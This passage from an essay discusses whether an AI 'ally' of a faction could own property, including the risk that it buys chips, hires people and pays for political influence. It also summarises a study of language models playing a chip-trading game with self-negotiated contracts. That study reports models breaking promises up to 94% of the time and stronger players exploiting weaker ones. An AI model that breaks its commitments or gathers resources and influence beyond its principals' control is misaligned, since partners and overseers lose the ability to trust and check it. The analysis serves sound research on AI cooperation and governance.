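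Property can also make the ally more dangerous. An AI that saves its earnings could legally buy chips, hire people and pay for political influence. The faction could forbid it to own computing power or weapons, but it could still buy a great deal indirectly. If there were many copies of one model, lawmakers would also have to decide whether they shared one bank account and whether each had to pay the others' debts.

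Letting AI systems keep their wages would also reduce developers' incentive to invest, since a company that spends billions on training a system expects to keep what it earns. The law could let developers take a share of the wages for a fixed period, like a patent term, but the AI would then have less to lose from a conflict during that period, which might include the war.

One argument for letting an AI ally own property is that a court could then take some of it away. At present, the faction can threaten only to cut the ally's computing time or delete it, and a threat of deletion over a minor failure, such as a late train, is too extreme to be believable. An ally with savings could pay a fine. This helps most in a country at peace, where an AI can trade with many people and none of them controls the courts. After a war, the faction would be both the ally's main customer and the government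 that appoints the judges.

### Contracts that language models wrote

Whether AI systems can use contracts well is a separate question. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested six language models in a game on a board of 16 squares. Two copies of the same model each tried to reach the far corner, and each had to give up a chip of the right colour for every square. One player started with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, so they often needed each other's chips. A player that reached the corner scored 20 points plus 5 for each chip it had left, and a player that did not scored nothing.

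In the main version, the players couldn't swap chips and could only promise to pay for some of each other's later moves. They were free to break these promises, so a player who helped first risked getting nothing back. Without contracts, players broke 32% of the promises when they came due. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Chinese Qwen models. Together the two players earned 77% of the maximum possible.

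Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, another AI model turned the agreement into a short program that listed who would provide the chips for which squares, and both players had to approve it. The program transferred the chips automatically. A player who lacked a chip it had promised scored zero. These coded contracts raised the joint reward from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

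Contracts in ordinary language did much worse. The players kept the record of their conversation, and the other AI model decided before each move whether the agreement covered it. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 46% of the time with these contracts, 61% with no contract and 79% with coded ones. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, roughly 1.3 per player when each needed 2, but players with ordinary-language contracts were less likely to make the extra deals that would have filled the gap. When they refused one, they gave the contract as the reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under coded contracts. An incomplete agreement can therefore do harm if the partners treat it as complete, and a vague wartime promise of cooperation might discourage a faction and its ally from negotiating what they still need.

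On some boards, only one of the two players could reach the corner alone. Coded contracts raised the weaker player's average reward by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. About half of these contracts gave both players the same number of squares, so the stronger player seldom used its advantage. Under contracts over points, the players could promise each other part of the reward for finishing, and on 39% of the unequal boards only one of them was promised anything. Stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers gained 7.4 points on average. The form of the contract thus affected how far the stronger player exploited the weaker one, even with the same models and boards.

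The test was much easier than a peace settlement. Each game was played once between two copies of the same model, all six models dated from 2025, and most combinations ran only once on each board. The players knew the whole board from the start, and Wyse and colleagues expect coded contracts to do less well where people cannot foresee every outcome. Enforcement was also perfect, because the game's program moved the chips and neither player could alter it. A faction and its ally could write similar code to divide computing time, but it would run in a data centre that one of them controls.
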